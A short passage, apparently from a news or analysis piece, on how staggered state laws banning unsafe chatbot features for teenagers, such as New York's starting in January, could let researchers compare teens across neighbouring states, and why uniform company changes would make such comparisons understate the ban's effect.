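The new laws could provide some of the missing evidence, because they take effect at different times in different places. Researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in neighbouring states before and after the ban on unsafe features begins in January. But if companies make the same changes to their chatbots everywhere, teenagers in the neighbouring states will be protected too, and the comparison will understate the ban's effect.
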